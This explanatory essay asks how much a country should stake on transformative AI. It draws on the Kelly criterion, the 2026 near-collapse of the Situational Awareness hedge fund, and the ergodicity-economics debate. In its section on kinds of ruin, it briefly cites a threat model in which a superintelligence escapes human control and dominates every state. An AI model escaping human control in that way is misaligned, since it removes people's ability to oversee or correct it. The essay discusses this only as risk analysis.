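# How much a country should bet on transformative AI when some losses are permanent

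## What countries stake on transformative AI and what counts as ruin

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and the balance of power about as much as industrialisation did, or more. The term comes from the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, where Karnofsky, in *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence* (2016), defined it by comparison with the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Transformative AI is defined by its effects, whereas artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by its ability to match people at nearly all cognitive work, so a system could transform an economy while remaining poor at many things people do well. Muehlhauser (2019) reported in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"* that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it, so growth rates may help show the scale.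 Jones (2023) notes in *The A.I. Dilemma* that American income per head has grown about 18-fold since 1870, at roughly 2% a year. Income doubles every 35 years at that rate, but would double about every seven at the 10% a year Jones assumes for very capable AI.

Leaders who believe that AI will pay off on that scale still have to decide how much their country should commit and how fast it should go. Being right about the payoff does not settle either question, because staking too much on even a very good bet can ruin a country.

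The belief has several sources in the United States, which Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, described in a *Foreign Policy* essay in August 2026. AI firms want wealth and influence. Treasury officials see a productivity boom as their best hope of escaping the federal debt. Security officials think that whoever reaches AGI first will hold a decisive and irreversible advantage. Allison then asks whether an investor with a legal duty to clients would bet so much on a single industry. The Chinese business site Huxiu published a translation of the essay as *哈佛大学教授：美国正在豪赌AI，但要是赌输了怎么办？* (2026) (roughly, "America is betting big on AI, but what if it loses?").

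### Stake, bankroll and concentration

A country's stake is what it loses if its bet on AI fails, whether money, security or survival. The stake is measured as a share of the country's bankroll, meaning its total resources. That share depends a good deal on whether the bankroll is counted as annual output or national wealth. If national wealth is five times annual output, a programme that costs 3% of a year's output puts only 0.6% of wealth at risk. If the country's survival is at stake, the share is 100% however the bankroll is measured.

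Economists who study irreversible investment usually cap the loss from a failed project at its sunk cost. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that this assumption fails for AGI. In Tan's model, two states compete to deploy AGI first. If the winner's system is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers did not intend, both states suffer equal losses from the resulting catastrophe, even though only one deployed AGI. A country can therefore have far more at stake than the money it spends on AGI, even if it spends nothing.

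Concentration is how much a country's bet depends on one outcome. Suppose two countries each put a fifth of their capital into AI. One builds data centres that earn back their cost only if AGI arrives within five years. The other buys power stations, factory robots and software that raise output whether or not AGI arrives. Although both commit the same share, the first country's bet is far more concentrated.

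In the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?* (2026), the China specialist Kyle Chan described American developers as close to obsessed with AGI and the Chinese as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled": keen to use AI in manufacturing, health care and government services, and less interested in reaching AGI. A commentary from CFIR, a Greek foreign-policy group, adds that Beijing treats AI as one part of a much wider programme that also includes batteries, shipbuilding and biotechnology. The contrast is one of emphasis. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, finds a messy mix of approaches in China, with AGI moving up the list of priorities.

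Counting separate projects can also understate concentration. Allison points to chipmakers that invest their revenue in the AI firms that buy their chips. Shares in the chipmaker and its customer are liable to fall together, even though they look like two holdings.

Treating the country as a single gambler is a simplification. Segal points out in *The AI Balance of Power* that private laboratories hold the skills to build frontier models and much of the knowledge of their weaknesses. The money comes largely from big technology firms' advertising and other income, and partly from pension funds, according to David Edelman of MIT, who spoke alongside Chan. The state stakes its tax revenue, its defence plans and its citizens' safety. These parties face different worst cases. A firm worth $10 billion that causes $1 trillion of damage can lose at most $10 billion, and other people bear the remaining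 $990 billion, so the firm may sensibly accept a risk that the country as a whole should refuse. It is also possible that nobody chose the country's total stake. Edelman regards American talk of a race with China as partly an after-the-fact justification.

### Racing speed

The same pace of development can be prudent or reckless, depending on how well people can control what they are building. Racing speed therefore means how quickly a country advances AI capabilities relative to safety work.

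*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two AI developers. Each picks a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (the maximum), and its capability is the running total of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed rate *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the leading developer's capability is at or below the threshold. Above it, disaster has some chance of striking in each unit of time, and that chance stays the same or rises as the gap widens.

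Suppose safety work raises the threshold by *g* = 0.4 a year. A developer that starts level with the threshold and runs at full speed gains 0.6 on it each year, so after two years it is 1.2 above. If it then stops completely, safety work needs 1.2 ÷ 0.4 = 3 years to catch up, and the danger persists during those years because the capability already exists. Two years at full speed therefore lead to five years of exposure. A developer that held its speed at 0.4 would have advanced the whole time with no risk.

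The calculation treats *g* as fixed. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses a similar pair of quantities, the level of capability a developer can handle safely and the level it has reached. It argues that racing also damages safety work, because researchers get less time with systems at each level before the next one arrives. If racing lowered *g* to 0.3, the gap after two years would be 1.4 and catching up would take more than four and a half years. Nobody has a common unit for capability and safety, so these figures illustrate a mechanism and do not predict dates.

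Fudenberg and Koh model AI developers as firms, although they think the results might also apply to the United States and China. In their model, a disaster hurts these firms only by ending their profits. Developers that also counted the harm to everyone else would find restraint easier to sustain.

### Three kinds of ruin

Writers on AI use the language of ruin for outcomes that differ in who suffers and in whether anyone recovers.

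| Kind of ruin | Who suffers | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|
| Financial collapse | Investors, workers and taxpayers, chiefly in the country that made the bet | Usually, over some years |
| Permanent subordination to a rival | The country that falls behind | Perhaps not |
| Extinction, or loss of control to AI | Everyone, including countries that stayed out | No |

Allison compares a crash in AI investment with those of 1929, 2000 and 2008, and expects it to upset American defence plans and foreign confidence in American power as well as markets. Those crashes did enormous harm, but the American economy eventually grew past its old peak after each one. Even if a bankrupt AI company never comes back, its engineers and buildings are still there, and someone else can buy its data centres cheaply. So for the country, a financial collapse is usually a deep loss but not ruin in the strict sense,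 which is a loss after which the bettor can neither recover nor go on betting.

Subordination is the disputed case. It rests on the idea of a "decisive strategic advantage", in which whoever gets to AGI first dominates for good. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how this idea spread among American officials after the release of ChatGPT, along with the beliefs that AGI was close and would arrive suddenly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) takes the possibility seriously, arguing that a large enough lead could turn international relations from anarchy, in which no authority stands above states, into hierarchy.

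Others doubt that any lead would last. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that AI development has no finish line, that the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years, and that the gap between the best American and Chinese models has shrunk from over a year to two or three months. CNAS adds that a country with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and military power at a tolerable cost, and might fail.

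The nuclear comparison is weaker than it looks, because the United States did not use its four-year nuclear monopoly to stop the Soviet programme, and nuclear weapons did not help design better ones. People who expect a decisive lead think that AI will speed up its own development, so that a small gap widens before the follower can close it. Whether subordination is permanent depends mostly on whether they are right and whether the leader would use its advantage to hold others back, and a narrow gap today is not evidence about either.

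Extinction is clearly permanent. Loss of control is a broader category, because people might survive it but no longer decide their own future. Rendall and colleagues point out that a superintelligence that escaped human control could end up at the top of the hierarchy that states were racing to lead. Every country would then be in the same position, whether it had won the race, lost it or never entered.

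### Deep losses and absorbing states

Gains and losses on a bankroll multiply, which makes large losses disproportionately hard to repair. A country that falls from 100 to 50 has lost 50%, and it needs a gain of 100% to get back. In general a loss of a fraction *x* requires a gain of *x* ÷ (1 − *x*). That comes to about 11% after a loss of 10%, and 900% after a loss of 90%. After a loss of 100% the formula divides by zero: no rate of growth, however high, rebuilds anything from nothing. (The Kelly formula for sizing repeated bets, which limits the stake even when the odds are excellent, builds on this asymmetry.)

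Order can matter too. A country that starts at 100 ends at 100 whether it doubles and then halves or halves and then doubles. But suppose that below 60 its creditors stop lending and it has to abandon the programme. The country can then survive the halving only if the doubling comes first, because a halving at the start takes it to 50 and ends the programme before the doubling can happen.

In probability theory, an absorbing state is a state that nothing can leave once it has entered. Even a deep slump is not an absorbing state, because a country can recover from it. If a country in a slump has an even chance of recovering in each decade, the chance that it is still there after five decades is (½)⁵, or about 3%. In an absorbing state, that chance would stay at 100% no matter how many decades passed.

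The idea of an absorbing loss needs two qualifications when applied to countries. A loss can be absorbing for one party but not for another, as when bankruptcy ends a company but the economy around it recovers. And a loss that takes three centuries to repair is not formally absorbing, but nobody alive when it happens will live to see it repaired.

### Expected value and utility

The expected value of a gamble is the average of its possible results, each weighted by its probability. Suppose a single gamble on AI has an 88% chance of permanently tripling everyone's consumption and a 12% chance of killing everyone. If consumption today is 1 and extinction counts as 0, the expected value is 0.88 × 3 = 2.64, compared with 1 for declining. Someone who cared only about expected value would accept the gamble as long as the chance of extinction was below two in three. Economists call such agents risk-neutral,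 and both states in Tan's model are risk-neutral.

Hardly anyone values outcomes like that, since a third car is worth less to its owner than the first. Utility measures how much an outcome is worth to the people who live with it, and it normally rises more slowly than consumption. Jones sets its level from the value Americans appear to place on their own lives, around $250,000 per year of life. That is about six times average consumption, so if death has a utility of 0, life at today's consumption has a utility of 6.

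The value of tripling consumption depends on the utility curve. If utility rises with the logarithm of consumption, tripled consumption scores 7.10, and the gamble is worth 0.88 × 7.10 = 6.25. That is more than the 6 the country gets by declining, so it accepts. If utility is instead 7 − 1/consumption, which flattens faster, tripled consumption scores only 6.67. The gamble is then worth 5.87, and the country refuses. The highest chance of extinction worth accepting is about 15% on the first curve and exactly 10% on the second.

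The probabilities are harder to obtain than the curves. Jones observes that the payoff and the danger are linked, because AI powerful enough to transform living standards is also the most likely to threaten survival. A government that raises its estimate of the payoff should probably raise its estimate of the danger too.

There are also no past cases from which to calculate a frequency. Gunitsky (2026), in *We're all going to die?*, collects some prominent estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe: 10–20% from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, 20% from Elon Musk, and 10–25% from Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. Gunitsky accepts putting numbers on the danger as long as they are read as degrees of confidence, not lottery odds. The distinction matters for the gamble above because the decision can change within Amodei's range alone. At a 10% chance of extinction, a country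 with the logarithmic curve accepts and one with the flatter curve is indifferent, while at 25% both refuse.

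## How to calculate the bet size that grows fastest

In 1956 John Kelly, a scientist at Bell Labs, worked out a formula for how much to stake on a favourable bet that is repeated many times. The formula gives the Kelly fraction, the share of the bankroll to stake on every round to make the bankroll grow fastest in the long run.

A bettor who maximizes expected wealth can be almost certain to go broke. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and a bet on heads pays even money. Each unit staked earns 0.2 on average, so the bettor maximizes expected wealth by staking everything every time. But that bettor goes broke at the first tails, and the chance of ten heads in a row is only about 1 in 165. Average wealth after ten rounds is still more than six times the starting bankroll, because about one bettor in 165 has 1,024 times the starting amount and the rest have nothing. Hsieh and Barmish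 (2017) point out in *On Kelly Betting* that maximizing expected wealth means staking everything on any coin with an edge, however slight.

### Deriving the Kelly fraction

Suppose the bettor wins with probability *p* and loses with probability *q* = 1 − *p*. A win pays *b* units for each unit staked, and a loss takes the whole stake. If the bettor stakes a fraction *f* of the bankroll, a win multiplies the bankroll by 1 + *bf* and a loss multiplies it by 1 − *f*. After *W* wins and *L* losses, the bankroll has grown by a factor of

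(1 + *bf*)ᵂ × (1 − *f*)ᴸ

Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, *W* ln(1 + *bf*) + *L* ln(1 − *f*), and dividing by the number of rounds gives the growth per round. Over many rounds the share of wins settles towards *p* and the share of losses towards *q*, so growth per round settles towards

*G*(*f*) = *p* ln(1 + *bf*) + *q* ln(1 − *f*)

At the peak of this curve, a slightly larger stake neither raises nor lowers growth. Differentiating with respect to *f* and setting the result to zero gives

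*pb* ÷ (1 + *bf*) − *q* ÷ (1 − *f*) = 0

Multiplying out gives *pb*(1 − *f*) = *q*(1 + *bf*). Since *p* + *q* = 1, this simplifies to *pb* − *q* = *bf*, and therefore

*f* = *p* − *q*/*b*

The curve bends downwards everywhere, so it has no other peak. If the answer is negative, the bet is unfavourable and the right stake is zero.

The Kelly fraction never exceeds the chance of winning, however large the payoff. Suppose an AI programme has a 40% chance of success and otherwise loses all the money put into it. If success brings a profit of twice the stake, the Kelly fraction is 0.4 − 0.6/2 = 10%. It rises to 28% for a profit of five times the stake and to 39.4% for a hundred times. So even an enormous payoff does not justify staking almost everything on transformative AI unless success is also almost certain.

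For the 60% coin, *b* is 1 and the Kelly fraction is 0.6 − 0.4 = 20%. Growth at that stake is 0.6 ln 1.2 + 0.4 ln 0.8 = 0.0201, or about 2.0% a round. The last column below shows what a bankroll of 100 becomes after a typical run of 60 wins and 40 losses.

| Share staked each round | Growth per round | Bankroll after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5% | 450 |
| 20% | 2.0% | 749 |
| 30% | 1.5% | 437 |
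| 39% | about 0 | 99 |
| 50% | −3.4% | 3 |

Halving the stake from 20% to 10% keeps about three quarters of the growth. Growth reaches zero near 39% and turns negative beyond that, even though each bet is still favourable. At a stake of 50%, the expected gain is 10% of the bankroll every round. But a win and a loss together multiply the bankroll by 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and the bankroll still shrinks over time with three wins for every two losses.

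### What Kelly and Breiman proved

Kelly proved in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956) that a gambler who receives tips over an unreliable line can grow their money no faster than the line carries information. A line that is right 60% of the time carries about 0.029 bits per tip. A gambler who bets on its tips at even money can double their money 0.029 times per round, or about once every 34 rounds, which is the same 2.0% growth per round as before. A line that is right half the time carries no information, so no stake can make money from it in the long run.

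Kelly also argued that a gambler who stakes the Kelly fraction will, with probability one, eventually get ahead of anyone who stakes a different fixed fraction, and stay ahead. In *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games* (1961), the statistician Leo Breiman extended this result to rivals who vary their stakes based on past results. He proved that if a rival's expected log growth falls ever further behind the Kelly bettor's, the ratio of the Kelly bettor's wealth to the rival's grows without limit, with probability one. Breiman also proved that as a target level of wealth rises, any advantage another strategy has over Kelly betting in the expected time to reach it shrinks to zero.

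These theorems describe a limit that can take many rounds to approach. After 100 rounds with the 60% coin, a Kelly bettor has only about a 70% chance of being ahead of someone who stakes half as much. It takes roughly 1,050 rounds for that chance to reach 95%.

These formulas also assume that the bettor reinvests the winnings. In *Optimal leverage from non-ergodicity*, Peters (2009) recounts Kelly's exception, a gambler whose wife gives him one dollar a week to bet on horses. His weekly stake doesn't depend on earlier results, so he should maximise expected return. A country's wealth does compound, but whether growth is the right goal is a separate question.

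### Leverage and volatility

A coin has two results, but most investments can return anything within a wide range. Investors therefore use a second version of the formula, which requires only the average return and the volatility (the standard deviation of returns). Volatility slows growth even when gains and losses average to zero. A 20% gain followed by a 20% loss multiplies the bankroll by 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, a loss of about 2% per period, or half of 0.2². In general, volatility reduces growth per period by about half the variance, which is the volatility squared.

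Leverage is the ratio of a bettor's total holdings to the bettor's own money, so someone who borrows one unit for each unit of their own has a leverage of 2. Let *μ* be the expected excess return, meaning the return above what cash earns, and let *σ* be the volatility. A leverage of *l* multiplies the excess return by *l* but multiplies the variance by *l*². Growth above cash is then *lμ* − *l*²*σ*²/2, which is highest when

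*l* = *μ*/*σ*²

The best leverage is the expected excess return divided by the variance. In Peters's example, the excess return is 5% and the volatility is 18%, so the best leverage is 0.05 ÷ 0.18², or about 1.54. Cash also earns 5%. If these figures are annual, wealth grows at 8.4% a year without borrowing and 8.9% at the best leverage. At a leverage of 4, the expected return is 25% a year, but wealth shrinks by about 0.9% a year.

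A bettor who stakes *k* times the Kelly amount gets 2*k* − *k*² times the maximum growth above cash. Half Kelly gives three quarters of the maximum, which is close to the result for the coin. One and a half times Kelly also gives three quarters, but with three times the volatility of half Kelly. Double Kelly gives the same growth as cash.

This version gives much too large a stake when a rare loss is very large. Hsieh and Barmish give the example of a bet that gains 15% with a probability of 95% and loses 95% with a probability of 5%. Dividing the mean return by the variance gives a stake of 1.65 times the bankroll. A bettor who cannot borrow would therefore stake the whole bankroll, and it would shrink by 1.7% a round. Maximising log growth directly gives a stake of two thirds of the bankroll, which would then grow by 4.0% a round. A government that sized an AI programme from the day-to-day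 volatility of technology shares could make the same mistake, because that volatility is a poor measure of the risk of rare disasters.

### Losses along the way

Even a bettor who knows the odds and bets exactly the Kelly fraction should expect deep losses at some point. We can calculate the chance of halving the bankroll by using the bankroll's reciprocal (1 divided by the bankroll). When a bettor stakes 20% on the 60% coin, a win divides the reciprocal by 1.2 and a loss divides it by 0.8. On average, a round multiplies it by 0.6/1.2 + 0.4/0.8 = 1, so the reciprocal's expected value stays the same.

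Now start with a bankroll of 1. If the bankroll ever falls to one half, the reciprocal at that moment is 2. If it never does, the bankroll eventually grows without limit and the reciprocal shrinks towards 0. For the average to stay at 1, the chance of halving has to be one half. (With a real coin it is a little lower, because the bankroll can jump from above one half to below it.)

At half Kelly, the cube of the reciprocal of the bankroll stays nearly level on average instead. Halving the bankroll raises that cube from 1 to 8, so the chance of ever halving is 1 in 8. In general, under the continuous approximation, a bettor at *k* times Kelly has a chance of *x*^(2/*k* − 1) of ever falling to a share *x* of the starting bankroll.

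| Stake | Share of maximum growth | Chance of ever halving | Chance of ever losing 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter Kelly | 44% | 0.8% | 1 in 10 million |
| Half Kelly | 75% | 12.5% | 0.1% |
| Full Kelly | 100% | 50% | 10% |
| One and a half times Kelly | 75% | 79% | 46% |
| Double Kelly | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Many gamblers and investors therefore use fractional Kelly, staking a fixed part of the Kelly fraction. Moving from full to half Kelly reduces growth by a quarter and the chance of capital falling to half its starting level by three quarters. The trade looks better still for a country that cannot carry on after a large loss, because its programme could end before it gained much from faster long-run growth. A country that starts at 100 and loses its creditors below 60, as in the earlier example, has a 60% chance of falling that far at full Kelly and about a 22% chance at half Kelly.

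Betting the Kelly fraction can lead to large losses even when each bet is nearly certain to win. For a coin that wins 99% of the time at even money, the Kelly fraction is 98%, so a single loss takes 98% of the bankroll. Hsieh and Barmish calculate a 92% chance of at least one loss over 252 bets, about a year of trading days. For their bet with the rare 95% loss, the bankroll's largest fall from a peak averages about 90% at the Kelly stake. To keep that average to 20%, a bettor could stake only about a tenth of the bankroll.

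### Overestimating the edge

So far the bettor has known the odds. Suppose instead that the bettor believes the coin wins 60% of the time when it really wins 55%. The right stake is 10% of the bankroll, but the bettor stakes 20%. Growth is then 0.55 ln 1.2 + 0.45 ln 0.8 = −0.0001 a round, so the bankroll stays almost flat even though the bettor has an edge. Half Kelly on the mistaken estimate would have been 10%, the right stake, and the bankroll would have grown by 0.5% a round.

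Uncertainty about the chance of winning does not by itself justify fractional Kelly, although it is the usual argument for betting less than the full Kelly stake. Suppose an even-money bet is equally likely to have a 55% or a 65% chance of winning. At any stake, the expected growth is the average of the growth in the two cases, which equals the growth at a 60% chance. The best stake is still 20%, because the bettor is as likely to have underestimated the edge as overestimated it.

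The argument for betting less therefore depends on errors that lean towards optimism. Such errors are likely, because someone who looks through many possible bets and stakes most on those that seem best will tend to choose bets they have overrated. One remedy is to average one's own estimate of the chance of winning with the chance that would give no edge, which is 50% for an even-money bet. A bettor who estimates 60% would then use 55%, and full Kelly at 55% is the same stake as half Kelly at 60%. On any even-money bet, betting half Kelly is equivalent to this averaging.

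Errors in estimating volatility also matter, because the formula divides by volatility squared. An investor who estimates volatility at 50% when it is actually 71% takes about twice the right leverage. With no past cases to check against, a government also can't tell whether its estimates for transformative AI tend to be too high or too low.

### The collapse of Situational Awareness

In July 2026 an AI hedge fund nearly failed after betting too heavily on a forecast that may still prove right. Its founder, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, had predicted in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that AI would advance much faster than most people expected. He then started the fund and gave it the same name. According to The Free Press, the fund bought shares in data-centre builders and chipmakers, and bet against software companies because it expected AI to destroy their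 business soon.

*The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026) says the fund reached about $45 billion at its peak, but Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* puts its assets before the crisis at "more than $20bn". Citing *The Wall Street Journal*, Roytburg gives the fund's leverage as three to four times and explains this as borrowing three to four dollars for each dollar of capital, but borrowing that much would give leverage of four to five times.

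At fourfold leverage, an investor with 100 of their own money borrows 300 and holds shares worth 400. A 25% fall in the shares leaves the investor with nothing, because the remaining 300 is all owed to the lenders. Even a 10% fall causes trouble. The shares are then worth 360 and only 60 of that is the investor's own money, so leverage has risen to six. To return to fourfold leverage, the investor has to cut the holdings to 240 by selling a third of the shares while prices are falling.

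Something close to this happened in late July. Many of the fund's AI shares fell by about 30%, and the software shares the fund had bet against rose by a similar amount, according to The Free Press. Banks demanded more collateral, Roytburg reports, and the fund sold shares to meet those demands, which pushed prices down further. Rival traders worked out what Aschenbrenner held and bet that the fund would have to sell. Kelly's formula assumes that the size of a bet does not change the odds, but this fund was large enough to change them.

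On 30 July Citadel, a much larger hedge fund, bought most of the fund's listed shares at more than 10% below their market value. The fund had about $10 billion left. Aschenbrenner told investors that it was down 67% for the month and still up 80% for the year. With fourfold leverage on the whole portfolio, a 30% fall would have lost more than the fund's entire value, so either the leverage applied to only part of the portfolio or the fund had already reduced its positions. The fund also held a large stake in Anthropic, which was not yet listed on the stock market. Lenders will not accept such shares as security, so they could not force Aschenbrenner to sell them.

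Brown (2026), a former head of financial market research at the investment firm AQR, argues in *Hedge fund's 439% return should have been the warning* that the fund's return in the first half of 2026 was an earlier warning. Brown generously assumes that a concentrated AI portfolio earned 40% a year above cash with a volatility of 50%. The leverage that gives the fastest growth is then 0.40 ÷ 0.50² = 1.6. At that leverage, the fund could expect to grow about 17% in six months. With luck, it could double in six months about once every three years, but a return of 439% would come less than once a century.

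By Brown's figures, a return of 439% or more in half a year is about 25 times as likely at fourfold leverage as at the best leverage. At fourfold leverage, growth above cash is 4 × 0.40 − 16 × 0.25/2 = −0.4 a year, so a typical investor loses about a third of their money each year relative to cash. But the results vary so widely that the fund would make 439% or more in roughly one half-year out of eleven. An investor who saw that return had good reason to suspect that the fund was betting too much, even without knowing how much it had borrowed.

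Brown slightly overstates the danger in writing that betting twice the Kelly amount guarantees losing everything. At exactly twice, growth above cash is zero, and the long decline begins only beyond that point. The Free Press quotes Cliff Asness, who runs AQR, as saying of the fund, "You never go full Kelly." On Brown's assumptions, leverage of three to four times is about 1.9 to 2.5 times the Kelly amount.

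Knab (2026), in *Damodaran on Situational Awareness*, reports that Aswath Damodaran, who teaches finance at New York University, blames conviction for the concentration and leverage that turn bad months into ruin. This fits the arithmetic of estimation error, in which five points of overconfidence doubled the stake. Brown also infers that nobody at the fund had the job of limiting leverage. Brown notes that Citadel probably carries more leverage than Aschenbrenner's fund ever did, but spreads it over thousands of positions under central limits. Spreading the bets lowers the variance, so the formula allows more leverage.

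How investors in the fund fared depended heavily on when they put their money in. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* reports a loss of 65% after fees for the third quarter and a gain of 88.5% for the year to September. Someone who put in 100 at the start of January had 539 by the end of June and about 189 by the end of September. Someone who put in 100 at the end of June had 35 by the end of September, and would need a gain of 186% to recover. AsiaOne's *Gen Z AI star Leopold Aschenbrenner's $57b hedge fund faces meltdown* (2026) reports that on 24 July, days before the sale to Citadel, Aschenbrenner suggested to investors that it was a good time to add money.

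The fund returned to the stock market in September. By the end of that month it held more than $440 million of shares in SharonAI, an Australian data-centre company, as well as options on several AI suppliers, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff*. SharonAI's shares fell 58% in October. It is unclear whether the fund still held them, but the stake was only about 4.4% of a $10 billion fund, so losing 58% of it would have cost the fund about 2.6%, which is easy to survive.

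Aschenbrenner told investors after July that the fund would put more weight on avoiding catastrophic losses. By November he was talking to banks about borrowing again and looking for a chief risk officer, although neither the borrowing nor a plan to raise new money in 2027 was final. He has not softened his forecast. *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees 'full-on superintelligence in 2028'* (Dina, 2026) reports that his latest letter backs Anthropic and predicts that the chipmaker Nvidia will lose its advantage over competitors. Even if superintelligence does arrive in 2028, a 25% fall in share prices before then would wipe out a fund with fourfold leverage.

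## Whether one country with one history should maximise growth

Betting the Kelly fraction makes a bankroll grow fastest in the long run, but a country could reasonably care more about avoiding a terrible decade, or accept slower typical growth for a small chance of enormous wealth. Ole Peters of the London Mathematical Laboratory argues that growth over time is the right goal for anyone who lives only once, though many economists disagree. A country also has only one history, so how much it should stake on AI depends partly on who is right.

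### A coin with a rising mean and a falling median

*The Ergodicity Problem in Economics* (Peters, 2019) builds the argument on a coin toss that adds 50% to a bettor's wealth on heads and removes 40% on tails. Average wealth across many bettors grows by 5% a round, because 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.05. But one head and one tail multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 over two rounds, so a bettor who throws equal numbers of each loses about 5% a round.

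After 100 rounds, mean wealth is about 131 times the starting amount, and median wealth is about 0.5% of it. A bettor needs at least 56 heads to come out ahead, and about 14% of bettors throw that many. More than half of the money belongs to the one bettor in 62,000 who throws 71 heads or more.

A quantity is ergodic if its average for one bettor over a long run (the time average) equals its average across many bettors at once (the ensemble average). Wealth in this game is not ergodic, because average wealth across bettors rises while almost every bettor gets poorer. The change in the logarithm of wealth is ergodic. It averages ½ ln 1.5 + ½ ln 0.6 = −0.053 a round, both for one bettor over a million rounds and across a million bettors in a single round.

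Bettors can narrow the gap by tossing separate coins and dividing their total wealth equally after every round. Two partners lose only 0.2% a round, three gain 1.6%, and ten gain about 4%. A country can do something similar when it backs many AI companies that succeed or fail independently. It can't spread the risk of an AI catastrophe this way, because a catastrophe would hit all the companies at once.

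A bettor with no partners can still make money by staking only part of their wealth on each toss. The Kelly stake here is a quarter of their wealth, which gives growth of about 0.6% a round. Learning algorithms do not necessarily learn to do this. In *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026), a standard algorithm played an adapted version of the game and did better than a player who always staked everything, but it still ended with less than it started with.

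### Peters's argument for time-average growth

Peters thinks economics went wrong in the seventeenth century, when mathematicians began to judge gambles by the average of their possible results. That average describes what each person gets when a crowd pools its winnings, but someone gambling alone gets only one of the results. Peters concludes that people should maximise a measure of growth that is ergodic, meaning that its average across possible results equals one person's average over a long time. This measure is the change in wealth if each gamble adds or removes a fixed sum, and the change in the logarithm of wealth if each gamble multiplies wealth. In the second case, maximising it gives the Kelly stake.

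Peters and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann had put the claim more strongly in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014), writing that maximising the expected value of something non-ergodic "cannot be considered rational for an individual". They also thought the argument applied to anything that grows by a random process, not just money.

Peters's main evidence about behaviour is an experiment by neuroscientists in Copenhagen. Participants started with about $150 and made 312 choices between gambles over fixed sums and another 312 between gambles over percentages of their wealth. Every participant was more cautious with the percentage gambles, as growth maximisation predicts. Peters takes expected utility theory to predict that a person's attitude to risk will be the same in both settings.

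The result is weaker evidence than it seems. *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem* (Doctor, Wakker and Wang, 2020) points out that the experimenters paid out on only ten randomly chosen rounds from each set and kept the final sum between $0 and about $560, so wealth did not compound freely. Percentages are also harder to work with, so participants may have been cautious because they could not tell what their choices would lead to. The participants were also betting with only $150, which does not settle how much of a nation's capital a government should risk.

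### The economists' objections

Existing utility theory can explain why someone would refuse Peters's coin. Daniel Bernoulli proposed logarithmic utility in 1738, and the economist Roger Farmer notes in *The Peters Paradox* that anyone with that utility function would turn the coin down. Even someone who values wealth by its square root, and is therefore much less averse to risk, would narrowly refuse it.

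Doctor and colleagues add that expected utility theory doesn't assume ergodicity or parallel universes. The theory ranks probability distributions, and it applies just as well to a choice that one person makes once. The chooser weights each possible outcome by its probability and then lives with whichever one occurs, so the theory doesn't require anyone to receive the average.

Paul Samuelson's objection, from the 1970s, is more damaging to the case for Kelly betting. Arcos, Renner and Oppenheim (2025), in *A resource theory of gambling*, summarise it as saying that Kelly betting is right for people with logarithmic utility but not for people with other attitudes to risk. This is true even over a long horizon.

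A person can accept everything Kelly and Breiman proved and still have good reason to bet differently. With a coin that wins 60% of the time at even money, a bettor who values wealth by its square root gets the highest expected utility by staking about 38% of the bankroll, close to the level at which growth stops. After 100 rounds, a Kelly bettor, who stakes 20%, has about an 82% chance of being richer than the 38% bettor. Yet the expected square root of wealth grows to 7.1 times its starting value for the 38% bettor and only 4.4 times for the Kelly bettor, because rare lucky runs pay so much more at the higher stake that they outweigh the usual result. With more rounds, the Kelly bettor becomes even more likely to be ahead, but the other bettor's advantage in expected utility also grows.

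The same point holds for leverage. Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, compares the growth-maximising leverage, *μ*/*σ*², with the leverage that maximises expected utility, *μ*/(*γσ*²). Here *γ* (gamma) is the risk aversion coefficient, which measures how fast extra wealth or consumption loses value, and a *γ* of 1 is logarithmic utility. In the earlier example, the best leverage is 1.54 when *γ* is 1, 0.77 when it is 2, and 0.39 when it is 4. The formula does not include the length of the investment, so the best leverage is the same for one year as for a thousand.

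Toda's title calls Peters's programme pseudoscience for a different reason, that it has produced almost nothing anyone could test. Toda asks what the programme implies for someone who earns, saves and spends over three stages of life, a problem that economics students can solve. "Pseudoscience" seems too strong, since Toda also identifies a testable prediction, that investors choose a leverage of *μ*/*σ*². But the three-stage problem does expose a gap. Doctor and colleagues similarly observe that people want to avoid deep temporary falls in income and to spend more while they raise children. Countries also have to pay for pensions and schools every year, and the growth rate of their wealth doesn't show whether they can.

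Ford and Kay (2023), in *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, called Peters's approach traditional growth maximisation with "a new metaphysical justification", and argued that no general theory of risky choice can leave out psychology. Peters and ten colleagues answered in a *Reply* (2023) that Ford and Kay had misunderstood the theory, and that experiments support its predictions, which differ from those of expected utility. Ford and Kay responded in *Rejoinder on Ergodicity Economics* that their criticism remained unanswered.

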